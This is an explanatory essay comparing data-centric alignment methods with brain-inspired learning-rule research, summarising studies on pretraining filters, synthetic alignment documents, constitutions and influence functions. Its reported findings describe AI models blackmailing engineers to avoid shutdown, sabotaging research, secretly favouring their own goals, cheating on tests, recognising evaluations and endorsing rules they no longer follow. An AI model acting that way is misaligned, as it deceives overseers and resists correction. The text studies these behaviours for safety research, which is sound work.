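# Dividing alignment research between training-data methods and brain-inspired learning rules

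## The two research programmes and the parts of a learning system

AI alignment is research that tries to give AI systems the values and intentions people want them to have. Money and skilled people for it are scarce, so a foundation with a fixed sum to spend, or a researcher with a few years to give, may have to choose between two programmes. Researchers in the first work on the data AI systems learn from. They select the text a model trains on, write new text to teach it values, or trace its behaviour back to particular documents. Researchers in the second work on how systems learn, and take the brain as their guide. Some look for learning procedures that living neurons could carry out. Others do NeuroAI (the use of neuroscience to build or understand AI, and of AI to understand the brain) with safety as the aim.

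Framing the choice as one between data and learning rule leaves out a part of the learning system that matters at least as much. Identifying that part requires breaking the system into its components.

### Four parts and a one-weight network

In 2019 the neuroscientist Blake Richards and colleagues proposed describing both brains and artificial neural networks by three components: objective functions, learning rules and architectures. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of ways neuroscience might help, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) adopt this framework and note that one might add the environment or the stimuli on which the system trains. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, include "input statistics" as a fourth component. Any comparison that involves training-data methods needs this fourth component.

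Take a language model, a neural network that predicts the next word of a text, and shrink it until it has one job. It reads "The operator told the assistant to shut down, and the assistant" and continues with either "complied" or "refused". The *data* are a hundred such sentences from the web, 40 of which end in "complied". The *architecture* is the wiring, which limits what the network can compute at all. Here it is a single adjustable number, the weight w, which the network turns into a probability p of writing "complied":

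p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

The *objective* is the quantity that training tries to make small or large. For next-word prediction it is a loss function. If f is the share of sentences that end in "complied", here 0.4, the loss is

L = −f log p − (1 − f) log(1 − p)

and it is smallest when p equals f. The *learning rule* turns the error into a change of the weight. Gradient descent moves w a small step η in the direction that lowers the loss, which for this network comes to

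w ← w − η(p − f)

At w = 0, p is 0.5. One step with η = 1 takes w to −0.1 and p to about 0.475, and many steps bring p to 0.4.

With different data, in which 90 of every 100 sentences end in "complied", p ends at 0.9. A cruder learning rule, which nudges w at random and keeps any nudge that lowers the loss, reaches the same p more slowly. The architecture determines whether the answer can depend on who gives the order. With one weight, the network gives everyone the same answer. A second weight, attached to an input that marks the speaker as operator or intruder, would let it obey one and refuse the other.

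In a real network, the learning rule has to determine how much each of a large number of weights contributed to the error. ResNet-50, a popular image-recognition network, has over 23 million weights. Doerig and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem and say backpropagation is by far the most common solution. Backpropagation sends error information backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient for every weight. Standard backpropagation is not biologically plausible, because it relies on signals that would not be available to a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, needs only local signals, and biologists have observed it in living systems.

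The one-weight network differs from a large one in that its loss has a single lowest point, so every competent learning rule ends there. In a large network, many different settings of the weights can fit the training data about equally well, and two learning rules may settle on different ones. How much these differences affect what a model values is an empirical question.

### Pretraining, midtraining, post-training

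Developers train a language model in phases. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) represents this process as a sequence of pairs, each made up of a dataset and an objective, with every phase starting from the weights the previous one produced. The notation has no symbol for the learning rule, presumably because every phase uses some form of gradient descent.

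Pretraining uses a very large and varied body of text. Liu and colleagues find no standard definition of midtraining, so they use a working definition: an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than the fine-tuning that follows, that mixes more specialised documents with general text. If the phase includes no general text, they call it continued pretraining. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent.

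Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a complete pipeline of this kind for a family of open models. Pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one, and midtraining to 100 billion. After a short stage that extended the length of text the model can handle, post-training of the reasoning models went through three methods. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimisation it sees pairs of answers, and the objective raises the odds of the better over the worse. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards it writes its own answers, and a check, such as whether the solution to a maths problem is right, supplies the reward. The one-weight network can pass through a shortened version of the same course, with invented numbers:

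| Phase | Data | Objective | p at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web sentences, 40% "complied" | Predict the next word | 0.40 |
| Midtraining | Half web sentences, half chosen documents with 90% "complied" | Predict the next word | 0.65 |
| Post-training on demonstrations | Example dialogues, all "complied", stopped early | Predict the next word | 0.80 |
| Post-training on rewards | Sentences the model writes itself | Reward of 1 for "complied", 0 for "refused" | close to 1 |

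Only the data change from row to row until the last, where the objective also changes, from a loss to a reward function. The learning rule is gradient-based throughout. An earlier phase can affect a later one only through the weights it passes on. This example has only one weight, so midtraining overwrites whatever pretraining did, but a network with billions of weights can keep traces of both.

### What each programme changes

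Data-centric methods work on the second column of that table. Curation shifts f by selecting, removing or reweighting existing documents. Synthetic value data shift it by adding documents or dialogues, usually written by a model, that teach values or describe well-behaved AI. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour, which helps a curator decide where to intervene but doesn't itself change f. Such interventions can be narrow. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems amounting to roughly 1% of the training tokens, and modified neither the architecture nor the training algorithm.

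Research on biologically plausible learning rules instead replaces the update of w with one that uses only signals that could be available at a synapse. It can leave the sentences and the loss unchanged.

Safety-motivated NeuroAI is much wider than that. Mineault and colleagues evaluate eight proposals, none of which is a new learning rule. A rough sorting by the part of the system each would mainly change looks like this:

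| Proposal | Part it would mainly change |
|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Architecture and internal representations |
| Build embodied digital twins of brains and bodies | Data: recordings of brain activity and behaviour |
| Build biophysically detailed brain models | Architecture, copied from measured wiring |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Architecture |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Data and objective |
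| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Data: a sequence of training environments |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Objective |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | None: it examines the trained network |

Money that a funder sets aside for "brain-inspired alignment" could go to any of these, and a judgement about learning rules would not apply directly to any of them.

### Three borderline cases

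Some methods straddle the line between the programmes, or between the parts.

A *reward model* is a network that learns to score answers from human ratings. Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores, so the ratings are the reward model's training data and the reward model provides the assistant's objective. If raters prefer "complied" to "refused" in nine comparisons out of ten, an assistant that learns to reproduce their choices will choose "complied" with probability p = 0.9. An assistant that maximises the learned score will move towards p = 1, because "complied" always scores higher, unless the developers add a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. Paying for better or more representative ratings therefore changes the assistant's objective by improving the reward model's data. It doesn't change the learning rule, and it is closer to the data-centric programme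 because the skills and money go into collecting examples.

In *fine-tuning on brain recordings*, researchers record the brain activity of people reading the shutdown sentences, then train the network so that its internal activity comes to resemble the recordings. Doerig and colleagues note that networks can learn directly to mirror brain activity in this way. The recordings are data, the measure of resemblance is a term added to the objective, and backpropagation can update the network. So although this looks like the purest brain-inspired method, a finding that data matter more than learning rules would, if anything, support it.

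*Reinforcement learning* blurs the idea of a dataset because the model's own outputs become training data. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimisation, contrasts this with training on a fixed dataset: "The data distribution depends on the parameters." At p = 0.8 the small network writes "complied" about 80 times in a hundred, the reward strengthens that answer, and the next hundred sentences contain more of it without anyone curating them. People do choose the reward function, the starting weights, and the prompts or environment, the last of which Mineault and colleagues would add to the list. The starting weights matter because reward can strengthen only what the model already does sometimes. In the example, the average push on w is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at p = 0.8 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. If the earlier data had left "complied" that rare, the same reward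 would at first act about 160 times more weakly.

### The objective drops out of "data or learning rule"

If the small network receives a reward of 1 for "refused" instead of "complied", with the same starting weights and gradient rule, p falls towards 0. We could not have predicted this difference by deciding whether data matter more than the learning rule, because neither changed.

The omission matters if the objective is unsettled, and some of the researchers closest to neuroscience think it is the least settled part of a learning system. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesise that the brain optimises many cost functions, which differ between regions and change over development. In a later essay in Asterisk, the author argues that AI has substantially mastered architectures and learning rules, while the signals that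 drive training remain "deeply underexplored". The essay draws on the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who divides the brain into a subsystem that learns and a mostly hardwired one that steers it with rewards. Mineault and colleagues give a practical reason to focus on the objective: architectures and learning can depend strongly on the hardware, whereas a loss function is "implementation-free" and so easier to transfer from a brain to a machine.

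Grouping research on new learning rules with research on the brain's reward functions as "brain-inspired" makes arguments for one seem to support the other. Strong evidence that data matter more than learning rules would be a reason to spend less on new learning rules, but not to stop studying the brain's reward functions. Likewise, a persuasive case for studying reward functions is not a reason to fund a laboratory that wants to replace backpropagation.

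### Data dominance, hedge value, capability externality

*Data dominance* is the claim that, across the learning rules likely to be used, training data explain most of the difference in what models represent and value. To test it, researchers could fix the architecture and objective, train a model for every combination of several datasets and learning rules, and score each model on a trait such as how often it complies with a shutdown order. Data dominance holds if the choice of dataset accounts for more than half of the variance in the scores.

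That share depends heavily on which datasets and rules go into the grid. Suppose two learning rules produce scores 6 points apart whatever the data. If two datasets produce scores 50 points apart, data explain about 99% of the variance. If the datasets produce scores only 4 points apart, data explain about 31%. An experimenter can therefore get either answer by choosing how different the datasets are, so the result depends largely on which datasets and rules count as "likely to be used". If every developer keeps to backpropagation, data dominance over learning rules is true but tells us little, because the learning rule doesn't vary. The definition also groups representations with values, though two models could represent the world in similar ways and still value different things.

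The *hedge value* of a line of research is the value it has because it would help in futures where the main line fails. If q is the probability of such a future and b is the amount by which the research would raise the chance of a good outcome in it, hedge value is q × b. For example, if q is 20% and b is one percentage point, the hedge value is 0.2 percentage points. A project that helps only where data-centric methods already succeed has no hedge value. Because b counts only the benefit of starting early, work that could wait until the main line had visibly failed and still finish in time loses most of its hedge value.

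Byrnes's theory illustrates both factors in the product. The *Asterisk* essay concedes that the theory has little bearing on AI safety if large language models prove sufficient for general intelligence, so nearly all of its value for alignment is hedge value. According to the essay, testing the theory would probably take brain-mapping megaprojects and more than a few years, which is an argument for starting early.

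*Capability externality* is the extent to which safety research makes AI more capable at a given date than it would have been without that research. Mineault and colleagues consider this in their evaluation, preferring approaches that help safety "while not drastically increasing capability". Either research programme can have this effect. A learning rule that trained networks on far less energy would help careless developers as well as careful ones, and so would a better method for picking high-quality documents.

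### Money, researchers and compute

These resources cannot be freely exchanged for one another. Compute, the processor time used in training, has something like a market price. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 processors, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. That figure excludes any research that might have changed the training recipe. A single training run by Tice and colleagues, on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, used about 20,000 H100-hours, or about $40,000 at the same price. Midtraining took about a day and a half of the Olmo schedule and cost roughly $74,000, so an experiment confined to that phase costs a small fraction of one that trains a model from scratch.

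Researchers are harder to move between the programmes than money is. Someone who has spent ten years recording from neurons cannot become a specialist in training data within a year. Partly for that reason, the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues is written for practising neuroscientists as well as funders. Some of the people they hope to recruit do not yet work on alignment, and for them the alternative to NeuroAI may be ordinary neuroscience. Money can pay for either programme at short notice, but it buys mostly processor time and engineers for training-data work, and laboratories and years of measurement for much of the brain-inspired work. A single portfolio could therefore give the brain-inspired programme a third of the money, most of the neuroscientists and almost none of the compute.

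## Choosing and writing training data to shape values

### How chosen text enters a training run

A pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so developers use software to give each one a label or a score. A rule then determines whether to keep the document, delete it, tag it with a warning or have another model rewrite it. Developers usually replace deleted documents with other text, because otherwise they could not tell whether the filtering or the smaller amount of data had changed the model's behaviour.

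Adding text is simpler. Developers can repeat existing documents or have a language model write new ones, then shuffle them into the rest of the training data. Both are forms of upsampling, which means raising the share of one kind of text.

Added documents often make up only about 1% of the training text, but they can still outweigh the web text on the same subject. In the one-weight network, 40% of web sentences about a shutdown order end in "complied". Suppose a developer adds synthetic documents, all ending in "complied", until they make up 1% of the training text. Hardly any web text describes an AI system receiving such an order. If that text is 0.1% of the corpus (an invented figure), the synthetic documents outweigh it about ten to one and raise f among shutdown sentences from 0.40 to about 0.95. If the whole corpus consisted of shutdown sentences, f would rise only to 0.406.

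Deletion has less predictable effects. If a filter removes some of the "refused" sentences, f rises. If it removes every sentence about shutdown, f is undefined, and a real model's response depends on how it generalizes from text on related subjects. That is a drawback when developers want to give the model a value, but it can be what they want when they are trying to keep knowledge out of the model.

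### Removing hazardous knowledge

Filtering has worked most clearly on dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text without dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that could help either medicine or a weapons programme. They focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A few hundred steps of such retraining are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

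Their filter had two stages. The first was a text search of the corpus for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The second was a small classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, which could judge whether the remaining documents were hazardous or merely about biology. It used less than 1% of the computation required to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, 8.42% of the total.

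The filtered models performed about at chance on hazardous-biology questions when they had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives. Filtering did not measurably reduce their unrelated knowledge. The researchers then attacked the models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not teach the filtered models the missing biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics.

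A model trained without certain facts can still use them if someone supplies them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage. The researchers also went beyond deletion by mixing in synthetic documents full of false biology, but this often made the filtered models better at the test. They suspect that the documents helped the models guess by familiarising them with biological language, and that documents written one at a time didn't teach a coherent false belief.

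Deletion also takes knowledge away from legitimate users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an alternative that confines dual-use knowledge to particular modules of the network, which an operator can switch on or off.

Some developers' filters are still fairly basic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal information from a language model's pretraining text, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. The developers handled values separately, by post-training a second copy of the model on data about the principles it should follow. They then trained the final model to learn from both that copy and a more capable one.

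### Why a clean corpus does not supply good values

A model can't use a fact it lacks, but values are different, because a model that has never read about fraud still has to respond somehow when a user asks for help committing it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and compared several ways of treating the harmful part. They then gave each model safety training, fine-tuned it on harmless school mathematics, and counted how often it complied with harmful requests.

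| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harmfulness score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding milder harmful text, rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Adding dialogues that refuse the worst requests | 25.1% |
| Adding educational texts on why such behaviour is wrong | 20.0% |

Training only on the cleanest text made the model slightly worse than training on everything. Maini and colleagues say this happened because the model had never seen harmful material and so had not learned how to respond to it. Their full method, which also tagged harmful passages and steered the model's output away from text likely to carry the tag, reduced the figure to 8.4%.

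All the models looked about equally safe immediately after safety training. Differences emerged only after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics had partly reduced that safety.

The authors also suggest that the educational texts helped the model begin to internalise principles. The success rates can't establish this, because the texts were rewritten refusal dialogues and a model that had only seen more refusals would also score better.

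### Why text about AI might shape an AI's behaviour

Refusing harmful requests is only part of having good values. People who worry about loss of control also want to know whether a model would deceive its developers or avoid being shut down if it could. The training text most relevant to that behavior may be text about AI itself.

A pretrained model can continue a story about a pirate or a judge by drawing on descriptions of pirates and judges in its training data. Post-training teaches it to play an AI assistant. Its pretraining data also describes AI systems, in science fiction about machines that rebel and in safety research on how AI might deceive people. Tice and colleagues use the term *alignment prior* for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when it plays such a part. If stories of treacherous AI worsen that mix, and the finished model then acts accordingly,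 the result is self-fulfilling misalignment. This requires the model to act on descriptions from its training data in new situations, an ability that researchers call out-of-context learning.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some suggestive evidence from a commercial model. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more when that AI had a random name than when it was called Claude. The researchers infer that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the Claude character, and that outside the character the model fell back on what it had learned about AI in pretraining. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name cannot be the whole explanation.

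### A controlled test on small models

Tice and colleagues describe their study as the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text, varying only the material about AI. The unfiltered model started from the unfiltered checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

They measured misalignment with 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The misaligned option always had some practical appeal for an AI, such as keeping it running or gaining it resources. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI's goals. A language model wrote 2,671 of the scenarios based on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 based on a textbook.

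The researchers then generated thousands of synthetic documents for each article question, such as news reports, lectures and film plots. The documents showed an AI in a similar situation choosing one option and explaining why it had rejected the other. The researchers wrote none for the textbook questions, so the answers to those could show whether the effect carried over to new scenarios.

| Model | Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
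|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment upsampled | Web text, plus about 1% synthetic documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment upsampled | Web text, plus about 1% synthetic documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, and most of it comes from the filtered model, because synthetic documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by only six points on the matching questions and had no effect on the others. But on a questionnaire about Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic traits, the filtered model did worse than the unfiltered one and closer to chance. The authors think this is probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

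All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Most of the gap between the unfiltered model and the alignment-upsampled model remained. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the alignment-upsampled model.

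Other results were harder to explain. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. The authors suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. The alignment-upsampled model got slightly worse in post-training. They attribute this to the safety data, which covered toxic content and dangerous requests but included little on deception or power-seeking.

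The documents can also be added late in training. When the researchers added 500 million tokens of them in a short extra stage after midtraining, the post-trained model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen about ten times as many throughout training. Developers could therefore try the method on a model they already have. The method lowered scores on seven capability benchmarks by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points. On one test of physical common sense, the model trained with the documents throughout scored 55%, down from 66%, though some of that drop may be noise because there was only one training run per condition.

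The evidence on benign fine-tuning is more tentative. Tice and colleagues report that the alignment priors persist through further training on harmless tasks. An early draft made the stronger claim that this training pushed the other models back to their original misalignment and improved the models with good priors even further. The researchers later repeated the test with about a hundred times more data, got a negative result, and concluded that they had read too much into the pattern. The documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

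The kind of document also matters. The team tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, and these had much less effect than the scenario documents. This may be because much of a novel's text is plot and scenery, or because the scenario documents matched the test. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for long tasks with tools, so they only picked one of two answers. None of them went through the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

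### OpenAI's test after reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment on a larger model with reasoning training. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI (roughly 340 million tokens), another on the same quantity about misaligned AI, and the third on neither. They then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

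The versions ranked as expected on Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, with the aligned documents giving the best results and the misaligned ones the worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in conversation. The researchers ran seven evaluations, including one on real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to elicit deception. Aligned and misaligned documents gave similar results on five of the seven. The aligned documents did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone who threatens to replace it, and the misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both versions of the model did at least as well as the one trained without either set of documents. OpenAI's researchers think that training on documents about alignment, whether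 or not the AI in them behaves well, may make the subject more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning.

They also tested the models on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over several steps. Some were tests for covert rule-breaking, and others were programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The aligned documents gave the best results on two of the covert rule-breaking tests and the worst on another, and the averages for the three versions did not differ significantly.

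The authors call the experiments preliminary and give several reasons why the documents may have failed. They tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. They inserted the documents at midtraining because that was easier to try than pretraining, but starting earlier might have a more lasting effect. They also did not control for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that a scenario is a test. Training on documents full of AI safety scenarios could teach a model to recognise such tests and behave well only in them. If so, even the good scores would overstate the benefit.

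The amount of data looks like the weakest of these explanations, since Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from 500 million tokens added late in training. A bigger difference is that OpenAI tested the documents without safety training, whereas Tice and colleagues propose using them alongside it. OpenAI's experiment does show that the documents were not enough on their own in this model.

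### Constitutions and explained reasons

Anthropic uses a different kind of document, *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) detail the values and behaviour the company intends its Claude models to have. They say that the text plays a crucial role in training. Kutasov and colleagues describe some of the training methods and how they arrived at them.

In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Researchers first tried the most direct remedy, which was to train on similar situations in which the model behaved well. About 10,000 such transcripts reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with instructions to think about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. These responses discussed the values behind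 the right choice as well as making it, and the rate fell to about 3%.

In another dataset, a *user* faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of this data produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In the last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

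They also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who act well. A large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Ordinary documents worked better for teaching a model what the constitution contains than the same material in question-and-answer form. The researchers guess that models pick up facts mostly from documents in pretraining, and that chat data mainly teaches them how to use those facts.

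The improvement lasted through subsequent reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict OpenAI's result, but differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used environments that target harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's used mathematics and code. Anthropic's documents set out principles and a character, while OpenAI's described choices in particular scenarios. In the blackmail scenario, which both laboratories used in some form, OpenAI's aligned documents also helped. Nobody has published an experiment that varies these factors one at a time.

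Anthropic's account also warrants caution. It is a company's report on its own products, and its authors acknowledge that other laboratories may not get the same results. They don't know why the stories work, or whether just any stories about a kind AI would work. The trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, which suggests that they had not fully taken on the character. The authors also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

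### When later training conflicts with the documents

Training environments could realistically reward the wrong thing. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to values learned from documents when later training pushes in a different direction. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work by a set of rules and ignores cost, or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of synthetic documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest price led to the same choice.

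When the researchers tested the model on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. A model given the same fine-tuning but trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents determined how each model interpreted ambiguous examples, which is what advocates of the method hope for.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The drop is less surprising given that those 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that distinguished the two motives. Still, it suggests that the documents determined which motive the model followed only when later training contained no evidence favouring either one. The altered model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation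 about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether the documents could teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. They fine-tuned models on examples that required only five of the charter's seven clauses. The 110-billion-parameter model followed the other two clauses 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% of the time with them. A smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 37%. Both models gained less when the documents described the two clauses but contained no worked examples of them.

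The documents raised another model's adherence to the charter by 34% when it was fine-tuned on examples, but by only 8% when it was fine-tuned with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew.

The setting is artificial, and most conditions had a single training run. The authors copied public methods and expect that leading developers have better ones. But the result fits both laboratories' findings. Documents helped at Anthropic, where later training pushed in the same direction, and their effect faded at OpenAI, where later training was about something else.

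### What further money would buy

More runs of the small models would be cheap. Training each of Tice and colleagues' four versions five times, at about $40,000 a model, would cost about $800,000 in processor time and would show how much of the difference between them is due to chance. At the same price per token, a billion tokens of late-stage training on an existing model of that size would cost under $100, not counting writing the documents and testing the result.

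Larger runs would instead test whether the effect survives the long reinforcement learning that current models go through. Few groups outside the big developers can run such training at full scale, but the Olmo 3 pipeline is public and includes a reinforcement-learning stage. Tice and colleagues used the pipeline's earlier post-training stages but not that one. Adding it, first with safety data and then without, would modestly extend their work and help explain why OpenAI's results differ from Anthropic's.

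The obvious way to compare other data mixtures is to train versions of the same base model on equal amounts of scenario documents, constitution documents, stories and worked advice, and then give every version the same later training. The main expense may be good writing. Anthropic's figures suggest that one round of careful rewriting can matter more than a large increase in the quantity of text, and the failed biology documents show that text produced in bulk can fail when it has no coherent picture behind it. Training-data attribution might eventually help researchers choose between mixtures.

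Any new money should probably go to better tests first, because without them a funder couldn't tell whether the larger runs and new mixtures had worked. Tice and colleagues used most of their test questions to write their documents. Anthropic found that training on situations like its tests lowered the scores on those tests without improving the model's behaviour on other measures. Baines and colleagues' altered model still gave favourable answers about a charter it had largely stopped following. A funder could pay a separate team to write long agentic tasks, keep them hidden from the people who write the training data, and check in each case whether the model had recognised the task as a test. In some of the tasks, good behaviour should lower the model's reward, because models under that kind of pressure stopped acting on the values that documents had taught them.

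## Tracing behaviour back to training data

The experiments described so far change a model's training data and then measure its behaviour. In training-data attribution, researchers instead start from something a finished model does, such as defying a shutdown order, and look for the training examples that caused it.

Here, a training example "caused" a behaviour to the extent that retraining the model in the same way without that example changes the behaviour. The one-weight network learned from 100 sentences, 40 of which ended in "complied". Without one of those 40, it would learn from 39 in 99, and p would fall from 0.400 to 0.394. That sentence's influence on p is therefore about 0.006.

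Measuring influence this way takes a separate training run for every example. One of Tice and colleagues' small models cost roughly $40,000 to train, and at that price, covering a corpus of 100 million documents would cost $4 trillion. Researchers therefore estimate what retraining would do.

### The influence-function estimate

The best-known estimate is the influence function, an older tool from statistics that *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted to modern machine learning. The method calculates what would happen if an example counted very slightly more or less in training, then extrapolates to deleting it.

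Let θ stand for the model's weights, L(z, θ) for its loss on example z, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n training examples. Suppose training finds the weights θ̂ at which R is lowest. The gradient of R, written ∇R, is the list of its slopes with respect to every weight, and at the lowest point they are all zero:

∇R(θ̂) = 0

Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The lowest point shifts by a small amount Δ, and the slopes at the new point are again zero:

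∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly each slope of R changes as each weight moves. The gradient of L changes a little too, but ε multiplies that change, and the product of two small numbers is small enough to ignore. That leaves

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Every example has weight 1/n in the average, so deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/n. To get from the weights to a behaviour φ, such as the loss on a particular answer, multiply the shift by the gradient of φ:

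change in φ ≈ (1/n) × ∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

(The raised T means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.)

The gradient on the right is the push that z exerts on the weights during training. A surprising sentence pushes much harder than one the model already predicts well. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts that push into movement. The same push moves the weights much further in directions where the loss is flat than in directions where it curves steeply, since the other examples hold the weights in place in the steep directions. The gradient on the left measures how much the behaviour changes when the weights move. An example can shift the weights a long way without influencing φ if φ doesn't depend on the weights that moved.

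The learning rule appears nowhere in the formula, because the derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point.

### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the model is a single number θ. With the least-squares loss ½(x − θ)² for each number x, the best fit is the mean, 3.

The gradient of the 6's loss at θ = 3 is 3 − 6 = −3. The Hessian is 1 because every number's loss has a second derivative of 1. The formula therefore predicts that deleting the 6 will shift the fit by (1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1, from 3 to 2. The actual new fit is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5.

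The error comes from the term that the derivation ignored. Each of the three numbers supplies a third of the curvature that holds the fit in place, so deleting the 6 removes a third of the curvature along with the 6's pull. With only 2/3 of the curvature left, the same push moves the fit by 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5, the right answer. The term is negligible when ε is tiny, but here ε is −1/3.

When the model is a mean, the fraction of the true change that the estimate misses equals the fraction of the data deleted. The estimate misses a third of the change in this example, a millionth when one document in a million is deleted, and a fifth when a developer filters out 20% of a dataset. This kind of error hardly matters for single documents, but it matters for large-scale filtering.

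The formula also treats the behaviour φ as linear, which can add a further error. Let φ be the loss on a new number, 2, measured as half the squared error. When the fit is 3, the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that deletion will change the loss by −1, to −0.5. This loss can't be negative, and its true value after deletion is 0.125.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

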